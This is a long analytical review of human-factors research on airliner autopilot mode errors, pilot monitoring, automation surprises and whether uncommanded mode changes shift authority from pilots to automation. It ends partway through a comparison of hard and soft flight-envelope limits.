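In approach mode, the autopilot follows two radio signals to the runway: the localizer, which guides it sideways, and the glideslope, which guides it down. Several pilots in the 1992 survey had reported being unable to leave this mode when they needed to. In one case, a controller suddenly told a crew on final approach to hold their altitude and turn left by 90 degrees. Neither altitude hold nor heading select would engage, so the crew switched off all of the automatic flight systems.

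Sarter and Woods asked the pilots in the experiment how they would disengage the mode if a controller told them to turn away from other traffic. Three methods worked once the autopilot had captured both signals:

- pressing the takeoff/go-around buttons;
- switching off the autopilot and both flight directors;
- retuning the first navigation radio.

Three pilots named all of the methods that work, and another three named two. Fourteen suggested at least one method that does not work. The most common was to press the approach button again. Others would have selected a different pitch or roll mode, as the crew in the survey had tried, or would have switched off the autopilot or the flight directors but not both.

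The figure of fourteen comes from the discussion of the results and does not quite match the results, which list seven pilots who mixed working and useless methods and seven more who knew of no procedure at all. Presumably the second seven also gave wrong answers. On either count, at least 13 of the 20 pilots could have named a working method, so the likely consequence was a delay while the pilot tried a useless one first. That delay could matter if another aircraft was closing in.

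The experimenters also made the glideslope signal fail in the simulator at about 3,000 feet. Some pilots took several minutes to notice that indications had vanished from a display they were looking at, though nobody timed them. Fifty-four per cent could then explain the consequences, and 15 per cent knew how a failure below 1,500 feet would differ. Those percentages fit a group of 13 but not a group of 20, so it looks as though some pilots did not answer.

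### Who knew about the vertical speed reversion?

During the climb, the experimenters asked the pilots what would happen if they selected too high a rate in vertical speed mode. Nine of the fourteen pilots with line experience knew that the FMS would revert to level change, but none of the six in transition training did. If experience had made no difference, the chance of all nine correct answers coming from the experienced group would have been about 1 in 84.

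Many pilots apparently learned something from line flying that they had not picked up by the end of their training. But five pilots who flew the aircraft for a living could not say what it would do, even though their employer had presumably judged them competent on it.

The experimenters never made the reversion happen, so the result doesn't show how many of the nine pilots who knew about it would have noticed it in a busy cockpit, or how many of the other eleven would have seen the letters change on the annunciator and worked out what had happened. The study is good evidence that pilots had gaps in their knowledge of uncommanded mode changes, but much weaker evidence about how often they missed one.

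### What the pilots did, as opposed to what they said

Some pilots entered a new target and then forgot to engage a mode that would fly to it. Five of the six transitioning pilots did this at least once, making nine omissions in total, while the fourteen experienced pilots made two. The forgotten mode was usually VNAV or LNAV. Pilots enter the targets for these modes on the control display unit but engage the modes with buttons on the mode control panel.

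In a related slip, eight of the 20 pilots, including five with line experience, did not set a lower altitude on the mode control panel before engaging approach mode. Without that setting, the aircraft held its present altitude, and the pilots were surprised when it did not descend.

Sarter and Woods compared entering a new altitude in the FMS with telling it to another pilot. The other pilot will understand that you want to go there, but the FMS also needs a separate instruction to act on the number.

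The experiment also recorded which modes pilots preferred. For an unexpected descent from 29,000 feet, 79 per cent of the experienced pilots programmed VNAV, while 83 per cent of the transitioning pilots used the simpler level change mode. For a climb to 5,000 feet shortly after takeoff, most pilots in both groups chose level change, which requires less time looking down at a keyboard. Sarter and Woods concluded that the transitioning pilots tended to use the highest level of automation whatever the situation. Their figures for climbs and descents do not support this, because the transitioning pilots mostly chose level change, the lower level of automation. A later version of the claim, that these pilots stuck to one method across different situations, fits the data better.

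At the debriefing, one participant said, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods took remarks like this as a sign that pilots overestimated their understanding and that surveys therefore underestimate the problem. They may be right, but the survey covered the automation in general, while the experiment concentrated on its hardest parts. Pilots would have looked worse in the experiment even if they had judged their own knowledge perfectly.

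### Errors that consist of doing nothing

In the third paper, published in 1995, Sarter and Woods reviewed their earlier results, along with studies of anaesthetists using computerised equipment in operating theatres, but reported no new experiment. They argued that the existing concept of mode error left out half of the problem.

Earlier research had looked at errors of commission, in which the user does something wrong, like the captain who cancelled his own altitude capture. It had left out errors of omission, in which the pilot should have stepped in but did not. For example, a pilot may do nothing during a speed reversion because he believes the aircraft is still climbing at the selected rate.

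Omissions are harder to study than wrong inputs because a flight recorder has no entry for an input the pilot never made. To count an omission, a researcher has to establish what the automation did, what the pilot should have noticed and what they should have done. Some omissions have no consequences, and these probably go unreported.

Sarter and Woods found a flaw in each available way of measuring awareness. Pilots' ratings of their own awareness are unreliable because a pilot who has misread the situation does not know it. In Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, researchers freeze the simulator at random moments, blank the displays and ask the pilot about the state of the flight. But a question about the autothrottle reminds the pilot that it is important. Sarter and Woods preferred to introduce events that would make an aware pilot act visibly differently, and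 then to interview the pilot, because a pilot can notice a change without acting on it.

Their own experiment relied heavily on questions asked in mid-flight, so part of the objection applies to it too. But here the bias probably favoured the pilots. They were prompted at a calm moment and did not have to act, yet most still gave the wrong answer about the aborted takeoff.

### The Airbus A320

All of this work concerned one aircraft, the 737-300, which left open whether newer designs had solved the problem. Woods and Sarter (1997) pointed out in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* that earlier studies had covered only the first generation of glass cockpits, all built on a similar philosophy. They surveyed pilots of the A320, which they described as having high levels of autonomy, authority and complexity. They collected accounts of automation surprises and asked the pilots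 how they monitored the automation and what they thought of the aircraft's unusual flight controls.

The accounts show that A320 pilots also experienced automation surprises. Like the 28 reports from the 737-300, they cannot show how often these surprises happened, or whether the newer A320 was better or worse.

Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, then used a full-mission simulation, which reproduces a complete flight with its normal workload. This answers one of the main objections to the 1994 experiment. Mode errors and automation surprises still occurred, but their character seemed to differ. The A320 seemed to create more situations in which pilots might intervene late, or not at all, when the automation was doing something undesirable. The 1995 paper had described this as an error of omission.

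Sarter and Woods suggested that the A320's greater autonomy and the tighter coupling between its systems were "possibly" responsible. The two aircraft differ in many other ways, and so did the two experiments. To isolate the effect of autonomy, researchers would need comparable pilots to fly the same flight with more and less autonomous versions of the same automation.

Between the two Airbus studies, Woods and Sarter (1998) drew their results together in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*. They concluded that crews generally realise they have misunderstood the automation from how the aircraft behaves, for instance when it flies through its target altitude, and seldom from the displays that show the mode. They thought surprises were most likely when the automation acts without being instructed to immediately beforehand, the pilot doesn't fully understand it, and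 feedback is weak. In *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*, a review of twenty years of research, Sarter (2008) again named poor feedback and inadequate understanding, and added the complexity of the systems.

Woods and Sarter quote one dissenter in the industry, La Burthe, who in 1997 blamed "clear misuse of automation" for crashes of "trouble free aircraft" and accused human factors specialists of opposing automation as such. Woods and Sarter replied that pilots and automation work as a team, and that a failure of coordination between them is neither simply human error nor too much automation. The experiments partly support this. Carelessness is a poor explanation when 16 out of 20 trained pilots give the same wrong answer, but the result does not show whether the training or the autothrottle should change.

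In the same 1998 report, Woods and Sarter found that problems appeared readily in simulators, where researchers had set out to find them, but only occasionally in airline service. Those in airline service usually did no harm, because crews noticed in time or the circumstances left room for error, but a small number contributed to near misses and accidents.

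## Why do trained pilots miss a change that is shown on the display?

A pilot who misses a mode change has usually had a chance to see it. On the Boeing 747-400, a green box surrounds each new mode on the flight mode annunciator for ten seconds. The pilot still has to look at the box, register the new mode, know what that mode will do, and step in if it is wrong for the flight. Researchers have recorded failures at each of these steps. They disagree about whether the main fault lies in the pilot's attention or in the automation's signals.

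### Where pilots look

In 2007, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens published a study that tracked pilots' eyes during a simulated flight. Mumaw (2000) describes the design in *What's it doing now?*, a set of slides from his time at Boeing. The pilots were ten captains and ten first officers from two American airlines, and all of them flew only the 747-400. They made a one-hour flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator without motion. Changes to the runway, altitudes and speeds forced them to keep reselecting modes. Afterwards the researchers tested what the pilots knew about the automation.

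*Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, a NASA review by Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), reports that the pilots studied spent about 2 per cent of their viewing time on the annunciator, both during take-off and during an approach on autopilot. On the approach, they spent 14 per cent on the attitude indicator and 9 per cent on airspeed. The researchers also checked whether each pilot looked at the annunciator within 20 seconds of a mode change.

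| Type of mode change | Pilot did not look within 20 seconds |
|---|---|
| The pilot selected it | 34% |
| Automatic and expected | 31% |
| Automatic and less expected | 40% |

Pilots failed to check about a third of the changes they had made themselves, so commanding a change seems to have had little effect on whether they checked it.

A rough calculation suggests that the green box did little to attract attention. Two per cent of 20 seconds is 0.4 seconds, or about one short glance. If pilots glanced at the annunciator once every 20 seconds on average, at moments unrelated to mode changes, the chance of no glance in a given 20 seconds would be e⁻¹, or 37 per cent, which is close to all three figures in the table. This assumes that a glance lasts 0.4 seconds; glances of 0.3 or 0.5 seconds would give 26 or 45 per cent.

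Mumaw and colleagues also describe a 2006 study by Björklund and colleagues, in which six crews each flew twice from Amsterdam to London in a 737 simulator. The mode changed 521 times, or about 43 times a flight. The researchers had eye-tracking data for 418 of the changes, and pilots did not look at 40 per cent of those within 20 seconds. Policy required crews to check each change on the annunciator and then call it out. Crews made only 146 callouts, and in 114 of them the pilot spoke before looking, presumably announcing the mode they expected.

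These figures may overstate how much pilots missed. The annunciator is a small target for an eye tracker, and pilots can pick up some changes with their peripheral vision, as Mumaw and Billman point out in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*.

### Small letters and missing symbols

Mumaw and colleagues discuss a model in which four factors determine where people look: how much an indication stands out, how often it changes, how much effort it takes to see, and how valuable the information is. The annunciator does poorly on the first two because it consists of a few abbreviations that change occasionally, while airspeed and altitude change almost continuously on the same screen. To judge the value of an indication, the pilot has to know which one matters at that moment.

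The information is also scattered. Mumaw lists the separation of the mode control panel from the annunciator as a possible cause of poor monitoring. Sarter and Woods liken monitoring a system through a computer screen to looking through a keyhole, because only a small part of the data is visible at any time.

Some failures remove an indication without replacing it. Near the end of the San Francisco flight, the glideslope signal failed and the diamond that marks it vanished. Some pilots in the 1994 experiment had taken several minutes to notice a similar loss. To notice a missing symbol, a pilot has to remember that it should be there, whereas a new symbol can attract attention. Barshi argues that supervisors cannot tell when to intervene if the machine gives no indication.

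Larger letters might not be enough, because pilots can also miss the effects of a wrong mode. Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, asked 12 airline pilots to fly landing approaches in a mode that holds a descent angle. During one approach, an experimenter triggered vertical speed mode instead, and the aircraft began to descend steeply. Ten of the 12 pilots did not notice this until the aircraft was well below its intended path.

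In *The “problem” of automation*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1990) blamed poor feedback for problems that others had attributed to too much automation. He compared a captain who hands the controls to a first officer with one who hands them to an autopilot. If the aircraft needs more and more correction to stay on course, the first officer will probably say so. The autopilot makes the same corrections without alerting the crew, who may learn of the problem only when the autopilot can no longer compensate. Norman thought such automation had an awkward middle level of intelligence, because a simpler device would leave the problem visible and a more capable one could alert the crew to it.

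The green box on the 747-400 shows only that the mode has changed. A first officer would also tell the captain why it changed and what the aircraft will do next. Because the box leaves out this information, the fact that pilots overlooked it doesn't necessarily count against this argument.

### Looking without understanding

In the 747 study, many pilots looked at the mode display but did not act on it. The experimenters had the aircraft cruise in VNAV ALT, a form of VNAV that holds the present altitude. To start down at the planned descent point, the aircraft has to be in VNAV PTH, which follows the stored vertical path. Four of the 20 pilots made sure they were in VNAV PTH in time. Of the other 16, nine looked at the letters VNAV ALT during the cruise but did not change the mode, and seven either did not look or have no eye data for that period. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed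 to descend were surprised and could not explain why.

On three other occasions, the experimenters made the annunciator show a mode that was wrong for that stage of the flight and left it there for several minutes. Ten or eleven pilots looked at it each time, and only one of the 31 looks led a pilot to call out the error. The slides suggest that the experimenters changed only the letters. If so, the aircraft was behaving normally, and some pilots may reasonably have trusted its behaviour over the label.

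Mumaw and Billman suggest several reasons why a pilot can look at an indication and not take it in. The pilot's mind may wander, or they may be listening to a complicated clearance over the radio. People also overlook things they do not expect. In an experiment Simons and Chabris published in 1999, almost half of the viewers who were following part of the action in a video failed to notice an unexpected event, such as a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

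The pilots may also have read VNAV ALT correctly but not known what it meant for the descent. That would be a fault in their mental model, their working idea of how the system behaves. A pilot with a good model also knows when a mode should change, and so when to look at the display. Mumaw and colleagues interviewed ten highly experienced pilots about difficult situations, such as a controller keeping them at cruise altitude past the planned descent point. A skilled pilot in that position expects VNAV to descend in a mode that holds a speed, then change to VNAV PTH when the aircraft nears its stored path. The pilot checks the annunciator for each change.

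A pilot with a gap in their mental model of the automation has no reason to check the display. In *A Second Interview Excerpt*, a slide from Hutchins's research, an Airbus pilot describes receiving a clearance to climb and wondering thirty seconds later why the aircraft has not climbed. The pilot calls not looking at the annunciator "one of my weak points". But the slide also explains that pushing the altitude knob requests a climb managed by the flight computer, and a hidden rule makes this available only when the computer is also managing the lateral path. This pilot was steering by a selected heading and should have pulled the knob. The pilot would have noticed the mistake sooner by looking at the annunciator, but would not have made it if they had known the rule.

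Other pilots know such a rule but do not use it in flight, which is the inert knowledge that Sarter noticed in trainees. Mumaw's account suggests this may be partly because courses for pilots moving to computerised cockpits concentrated on how to operate the automation and taught too little about why a mode exists or when to use it. A pilot taught this way might recite what VNAV ALT does without connecting it to a descent due in ten minutes. The knowledge test after the 747 flight helped to separate inert knowledge from missing knowledge, and it revealed gaps in pilots' understanding of the more complex modes.

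### Why experience does not always correct the model

Mumaw lists several obstacles that keep pilots from correcting a faulty mental model through experience, even though every surprise reveals something about the automation. Training on a new aircraft covers only the basics, and airlines expect pilots to learn the rest on the job. There they have no teacher, see too little of the system's state, and find its behaviour inconsistent because so many conditions affect it.

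If an aircraft levels off early and the pilot never finds out which stored limit caused it, the pilot cannot correct their mental model of the automation and will not expect the same thing on a later flight. Without that expectation, the pilot has no reason to look at the annunciator at the critical moment, and so again sees the aircraft level off without seeing why. Poor feedback therefore produces a faulty model, which makes the pilot less likely to use the feedback that is available.

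Workarounds can let pilots fly for years without understanding parts of the automation. One crew in the 1992 survey could not get out of approach mode, so they switched off all the automatic flight systems, which solved their problem but taught them little about the mode. Mumaw found that pilots seem to settle on a limited set of procedures, with no framework for reasoning about the system. If those procedures cover almost every flight, pilots rarely encounter the parts they do not understand.

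The result is miscalibration, a mismatch between how well people think they understand something and how well they do. After many uneventful flights, a pilot and the pilot's employer may believe that the pilot understands the automation, when the flights show only that the familiar procedures work. According to the aviation journalist Learmount, a review led by the FAA found that pilots too often had a limited understanding of how the automation worked and what it could do. They also disagreed widely about which modes suited which phases of flight.

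### How often automation surprises pilots

Laboratory studies cannot measure how often automation surprises happen in airline service. In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts (2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that the average pilot has about three a year. Pilots reported more surprises if they had less flying experience, used more complex modes or worked duty periods longer than eight hours.

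Fewer than 10 per cent of the surprises put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one of the 180 events that pilots described damaged the aircraft. De Boer and Hurts estimated that, once every one to three years, each pilot has a surprise serious enough to report. These figures rely on volunteers' memories, so they carry the same risk of bias as the earlier surveys.

The median pilot in the survey made 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year is about one in every 110 flights. At 43 mode changes a flight, the rate in the Amsterdam–London study, there would be nearly 5,000 mode changes for each surprise, and pilots would fail to look promptly at almost 2,000 of them. This estimate combines different pilots and methods, and some surprises have nothing to do with modes. *Understanding Automation Surprise* (Trippe and Mauro, 2015), for example, includes unexpected alerts and disconnections.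 But the gap is wide enough that an unobserved mode change can only rarely lead to a surprise. Usually the aircraft does what the pilot wanted, so not looking has no consequences.

### A lapse of monitoring, or ordinary sense-making?

Researchers explain the rare harmful cases in two ways. One explanation attributes the surprise to a lapse in an individual pilot's monitoring. AeroSafety World (2010) describes complacency as relying on and trusting the automation too much, then failing to stay vigilant. In a detailed version of this explanation, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) proposed that pilots may become more complacent the longer the automation works without contradicting their trust. In their account, complacency biases attention away from the relevant displays, and the pilot loses track of the situation.

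On the other account, the pilot is making sense of events in the ordinary way, but the automation gives poor signals. Rankin, Woltjer and Field (2016) argued that crews fit new cues into their current understanding of the flight until the mismatch becomes too large, and then they are surprised and have to revise it. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, prefers this view. His *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (2019) discusses an accident for which the crew had no relevant training, written guidance or documentation. More vigilance would not have given them that knowledge. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, criticise their whole field for treating people as unreliable machine parts, when human adaptability makes imperfect designs work.

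Norman's views draw on both accounts. In a later essay on automated cars, he wrote that automation is most dangerous when it handles most of a task, because the people supervising it learn to be complacent. On this view, the design causes the complacency.

De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used answers from the Dutch survey to test the two accounts against each other.

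| Question | If surprise is a lapse | If surprise is sense-making | What pilots reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does trust in the automation fall afterwards? | Yes, perhaps considerably | Not necessarily | 59% no change, 9% a marked fall |
| Who or what reveals the problem? | An alert or a colleague | The pilot | 89% the pilot, 7% an alert, 5% a colleague |
| What was the cause? | Too much trust, poor awareness | Poor knowledge of the automation | 63% system malfunction, 24% wrong input, 21% too much trust, 19% poor knowledge, 14% poor awareness |

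They concluded that all three answers favoured sense-making, but the support is weaker than it looks. They asked each pilot about the last time he or she had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", which makes pilots more likely to report surprises they discovered themselves. Like the 1992 survey, theirs leaves out mode changes that nobody noticed, which are the most likely to be lapses.

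The answers about causes are also ambiguous. De Boer and Dekker give 12 per cent for too much trust, but that is a share of the 315 reasons pilots gave. Pilots chose it in 38 of the 180 events, or 21 per cent. If the 19 per cent for poor knowledge is a share of events, as it appears to be, pilots blamed too much trust slightly more often than poor knowledge. The sense-making account therefore depends on the 63 per cent who blamed a malfunction. De Boer and Dekker argue that real malfunctions are rare in certified aircraft, so these pilots had probably misunderstood a system that was working as designed. That is plausible, and it would be a striking case of miscalibration, but they did not investigate the individual events.

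De Boer and Dekker also argue that terms such as "complacency" and "lack of situational awareness" explain nothing and end up blaming the operator. For example, an investigator finds that a crew did not notice a mode change, calls this a loss of mode awareness, and then gives the loss of mode awareness as the reason they did not notice.

Inadequate monitoring is a weak explanation if nobody has defined adequate monitoring. Sarter (2024), in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, reports that in 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board linked more than 80 per cent of accidents to inadequate monitoring. Thirty years later, Sarter still found significant gaps in what researchers know about effective scanning. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, argues that regulators have called for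 better monitoring although scientific knowledge of it is scarce. Even simple measures give conflicting results. In one experiment that Mumaw and colleagues review, the pilots who flew an approach best spent more time looking at the attitude indicator, but in another, those who looked at it more made worse decisions.

Researchers can answer the charge of relabelling by measuring awareness before anything goes wrong. Mumaw and Billman suggest asking pilots to call out anything that differs from what they expect, questioning them while a display is hidden, as in Endsley's technique, and testing whether they know what an indication implies. A pilot who does poorly on these measures has lost awareness even if the flight ends well. The term is therefore useful as a description, but researchers would still have to explain why the pilot lost awareness.

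An experiment could separate the two accounts by combining these measures with eye tracking and following each mode change from the display to the pilot's response. If the pilots who fail to act mostly never looked at the display, but can explain the mode correctly when asked about it in context, a lapse is the better explanation. If they looked but could not say what the aircraft would do next, sense-making with poor signals is the better explanation. The 747 study found signs of both patterns.

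Researchers could also have the same pilots fly the same route with better or worse feedback, and separately vary how reliable the automation had been on earlier flights. Complacency should increase with reliability even when the display stays the same. If better feedback greatly reduced missed changes at every level of reliability, that would support the sense-making account. The researchers would need to define adequate monitoring before the flights, so that they did not count a missed change alone as evidence of a lapse.

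## When does a mode change transfer authority?

Whether the cause is a lapse of attention or a poor signal, a pilot who misses a mode change is supervising an aircraft that follows a different rule from the one the pilot has in mind. This may be only a misunderstanding. But it may also mean that the pilot has lost some of the power to decide what the aircraft does, while still having to answer for the result. The argument for this stronger claim has four steps:

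1. The mode settles which agent decides a quantity, such as the rate of climb, and which limits apply to it.
2. Some mode changes therefore change who decides.
3. A supervisor who does not know of a change cannot approve, veto or correct it.
4. The supervisor remains answerable for the outcome.

If all this is right, authority has passed to the machine while the operator remains responsible. Read loosely, though, the argument would count too many mode changes as transfers of authority. On the Amsterdam–London flights, pilots failed to look promptly at about 17 mode changes per trip, and nobody would say they lost command of the aircraft each time.

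### When the decision changes hands

Authority over a quantity in the cockpit can mean choosing its target or making the constant small corrections that keep it there. In vertical speed mode, the pilot chooses the rate of climb and the autopilot adjusts pitch to hold it. This gives the autopilot control authority over pitch but leaves the pilot the wider authority over how fast to climb.

Most automatic mode changes redistribute only control authority. At the end of a climb, for example, control of airspeed passes from the elevator to the engines. A pilot who misses this change still has the same say over the flight, because both the elevator and the engines follow the pilot's targets.

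A mode change can transfer authority when the new mode has a target or limit that the pilot did not choose, or when the pilot's inputs stop having their usual effect. In the 737's speed reversion, the autopilot stops following the climb rate that the pilot selected and targets an airspeed that Boeing's engineers chose.

Authority can also lapse without passing to anyone. After the captain in Palmer's study cancelled the altitude capture, neither he nor the autopilot was deciding where the climb would end. Billings (1991), in the NASA report *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, warned that automation should never allow a situation in which "no one is in charge". Autopilots therefore usually signal a disconnection with a light and a sound, but the only sign of the captain's missing altitude limit was a blank space on the annunciator.

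Control can also return to the pilot responsible for the flight when that pilot is not ready for it. If an autopilot has been silently compensating for a problem, as in Norman's comparison, the crew may take over late and find the aircraft hard to control. Woods and Sarter call this a bumpy transfer of control.

### Authority on paper and in practice

A pilot who does not know about a mode change cannot approve or veto it, but may still correct its effects. The pilot may notice that the climb has slowed and fix it without learning which mode was responsible, and can usually disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand. Under the regulations, the pilot in command also keeps final authority throughout. Anyone who claims that the mode change transferred authority therefore has to explain what the pilot lacks.

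In *Cognitive Technologies*, written some years before he and Sarter studied cockpits, David Woods (1985) imagined an expert system, a program that diagnoses problems using stored expert knowledge. The program controls the questioning, the user supplies the data, and the program produces a solution. The user has the authority to override it in principle, but Woods doubted that this was so in practice, because the user has taken little part in the reasoning and can only accept or reject the result. Some users will always reject the output, perhaps by finding grounds to call the machine unreliable. Others will never override it, because a mistaken override would have consequences too serious for them.

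Woods called this a responsibility–authority double bind. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) defines it as a situation in which people are responsible for an outcome but lack the authority to take the actions they think necessary. People using the expert system can be faulted in hindsight for following the machine when it is wrong, for rejecting its solution when it is right, or for rightly distrusting it but then failing to solve the problem themselves. People who refer a problem to a human specialist generally avoid the bind, because they hand over the decision and the responsibility together.

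The clearest evidence in the book comes from a nuclear power plant that Hirschhorn studied in 1993. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, regulators encouraged detailed written procedures, and the plant's managers told staff to follow them word for word. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradictory. Workers were at fault whether they broke a procedure or followed one that turned out to be inadequate. Changing a procedure was slow, so they developed a covert way of working, which one described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said".

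Woods, Johannesen and colleagues call the research on separating authority from responsibility limited but consistent. The separation seems to make an organisation worse at handling events it did not plan for.

The plant workers knew what their managers had forbidden, but a pilot who has missed a mode change does not know there is a decision to make. The pilot faces the dilemma only afterwards, when someone asks why they did not step in. If the pilot had interfered with a protection that was working properly, someone would have asked why they touched it.

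This pilot has lost effective authority, meaning authority a person can actually exercise. The pilot loses it only over the quantity whose target or limit has changed, and regains it after noticing the problem and finding a way to correct it. How much the loss matters depends on how long the correction can wait. The Airbus crew whose old descent rate came back after an abandoned landing were close to the ground and had little time, whereas a crew in cruise would have had height to spare.

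### What command requires

Billings built a design philosophy on keeping authority and responsibility together. He assumed that pilots would go on bearing the ultimate responsibility for safety. From this he concluded that the human operator must be in command, and he set out what command requires:

- To command effectively, the operator must be involved.
- To be involved, the operator must have information.
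- The operator must be able to monitor the automated systems.
- The automated systems must therefore be predictable.
- They must also monitor the operator, since people make mistakes too.
- Each element of the system must know what the others intend.

An uncommanded mode change can break this chain in several places. In the example Degani and Heymann analysed, the pilot could not predict what the autopilot would do because the display did not show the altitude at which the capture had begun. The Airbus incident was partly a failure to share intent, because the autopilot kept a descent rate that the crew no longer wanted.

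Billings also argued that automation should not be "insubordinate". His example was a type of electronic engine controller that cut an engine to idle if it ran too fast, whether or not the aircraft's other engines were working, and that crews could not override by locking out the function. He saw management by consent, in which the automation acts only after the pilot approves, as one way to keep pilots involved. Some aircraft already needed only management by exception, in which the automation acts unless the pilot vetoes it. But he admitted that nobody yet knew how to keep consent from becoming perfunctory, which would leave the pilot with little more than a formal veto.

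Billings's principles explain well what pilots need in order to command, but they are a weaker argument that pilots should always have final authority. If pilots are responsible for decisions they no longer have the authority to make, an alternative to restoring that authority is to move some of the responsibility to whoever now makes the decisions, as happens when a doctor hands a patient over to a specialist. Billings did not pursue this because he treated the pilot's ultimate responsibility as fixed.

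### Strong, silent and difficult to direct

Dekker and Woods (2024), in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, describe the risk in terms of three properties of the automation. Automation is "strong" to the extent that people have delegated authority to it. It is "silent" if it has low observability, meaning the crew cannot easily tell how it is set up, why it did something or what it will do next. It is "difficult to direct" if the crew cannot readily change what it is doing as conditions change.

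An operator who can switch the automation off may still find it hard to direct. Woods and Sarter had already criticised systems that offer only fully automatic or fully manual operation. Someone who takes over the whole task in a deteriorating situation loses the machine's help just when the workload is rising. Woods and Sarter wanted users to be able to correct part of what the automation was doing and let it carry on with the rest.

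Pilots delegate some of the authority that makes automation strong when they select a mode, and the automation then acts on its own within that mode's scope. Designers and the wider industry delegate the rest before the aircraft enters service. For example, they authorize envelope protection to take control from the crew if the data it receives suggest that the aircraft is leaving its safe range of flight. An indirect mode change is hard to classify because the pilot's input starts it, but the automation then goes beyond what the pilot asked for.

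Dekker and Woods worry most about strong, silent automation that is also wrong. Following the mathematician Norbert Wiener, they call such systems literal-minded, because the systems cannot tell whether their model of the world is accurate and may respond correctly to a situation that does not exist. In two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to bad data from a single sensor.

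Dekker and Woods argue from accidents, which show that the combination can be fatal but not how often it occurs. Their terms are still useful because the three properties can vary separately. A strong system that announces what it is doing and gives way to the pilot poses little threat to the pilot's authority, and so does a silent system that can do very little. Woods (2025) has since extended the warning to AI agents that people trust with more authority.

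### Did the pilot agree to it?

Pilots know that an autopilot changes modes by itself. When they engage it, they could be said to accept everything it does, much as someone who hires a driver accepts the driver's choice of lane. On this view, an autopilot that reverts to another mode is using authority the pilot had already delegated.

A pilot who understands the speed reversion and still selects a steep climb has accepted that the autopilot may give up the climb to maintain airspeed. That pilot loses no authority when the mode changes, even if the change goes unnoticed. But more than half of the pilots whom Sarter and Woods tested did not know about the reversion, so they did not meaningfully agree to it by engaging the autopilot. At most, their airline and the regulator had agreed to it on their behalf.

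Consent is an even weaker defence of functions that the pilot never engages, such as envelope protection, which can be active while the pilot is flying by hand. The pilot consents to it only by taking a job on that type of aircraft.

### Can a change be hidden if it is on the display?

The flight mode annunciator displays the new mode, and checking it is part of a pilot's job, so a change that the pilot fails to read there is hardly secret. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) give this objection some support in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* They distinguish weak automation bias, in which people follow a system's cues, or the absence of cues, without consulting contrary evidence that is easy to reach, from strong automation bias, in which they follow the cues despite knowing of such evidence. They think the weak form plausibly involves negligence, and a pilot who never glanced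 at the annunciator might be negligent in this way. In that case, the mode change was not hidden, and the pilot had authority but neglected to use it.

Information can be available without being observable. Woods and Sarter use "data availability" for the mere presence of data, and "observability" for how much mental work it takes to get meaning from it. Their test is whether a display helps people notice more than they were looking for. In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), Mumaw likewise argues that automation can perform as designed and still lead to safety events if the interface does not convey the automation's state and behaviour to the crew.

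The proportion of people who miss a signal is a reasonable guide to whether negligence is the cause. If one trained pilot in fifty overlooks it, negligence is a natural explanation. In the 747 study, pilots failed to look promptly at roughly a third of automatic changes, which is hard to attribute to a few careless individuals. In Degani and Heymann's example, even a pilot who checked the annunciator diligently could not have learned the starting altitude from it.

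A mode change is hidden if a competent supervisor who is monitoring properly would probably miss it or fail to understand it. This standard will not settle every case, because researchers have not agreed on what proper monitoring is.

### Does a machine have authority?

An autopilot applies rules that engineers wrote. Arguably, it has control but no authority, because it has no views about how the flight should go and cannot be held responsible for it. On this account, the speed reversion carries out a decision Boeing made.

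The pilot has lost the power to decide the rate of climb, whether a machine or an engineer has gained it. "The automation took over" seems to be shorthand for a transfer of control to the machine and of authority to the people who designed it. The designers made their decision years earlier, without seeing this flight. They had time to think, which a pilot close to a stall does not, but their rule is only as good as their guess about the circumstances it would operate in.

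The objection is stronger against the idea that responsibility stays with the pilot. If the designers made the decision, they share responsibility for it. A captain's duty to account for the flight is also different from being to blame for it. Regulations can impose the duty regardless of what the captain knew, but blame should depend on whether the captain could have known, no matter who is actually blamed after a crash. The argument is strong if it means that the pilot remains answerable, but much weaker if it means that the pilot alone is at fault.

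### Protections that save lives

The speed reversion can prevent a stall. If a machine sometimes has to overrule a person to save lives, complaints about lost authority can look like professional pride.

*Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) uses probability theory to defend transfers of authority that the machine initiates, and argues that whether the human should have final authority depends on the situation. *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) makes a similar case for cars. A driver may misread the traffic and act on the mistake. If the driver does not respond to warnings, a system that can only warn will not prevent a collision.

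Billings preferred soft limits, which warn or resist but let the pilot override them. With a hard limit, the aircraft will not exceed the limit whatever the pilot does. He described the crew of a wide-body airliner who had to turn abruptly at 50 degrees of bank to avoid a collision, and several cases in which pilots exceeded the legal limits on load. Nearly all of those aircraft survived, though with damage, and he pointed out that hard limits would have prevented the manoeuvres.

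The evidence is weaker than it looks. The Airbus A320 has a hard bank limit of 67 degrees, so it would have allowed that turn. Billings also did not compare these cases with the accidents that a hard limit would have prevented.

The choice turns on what happens when the pilot and the machine disagree. Let p be the probability that the machine is right, given that the pilot is resisting it. A hard limit does less harm than one the pilot can override if

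p × (harm if the pilot wrongly prevails) > (1 − p) × (harm if the machine wrongly prevails).

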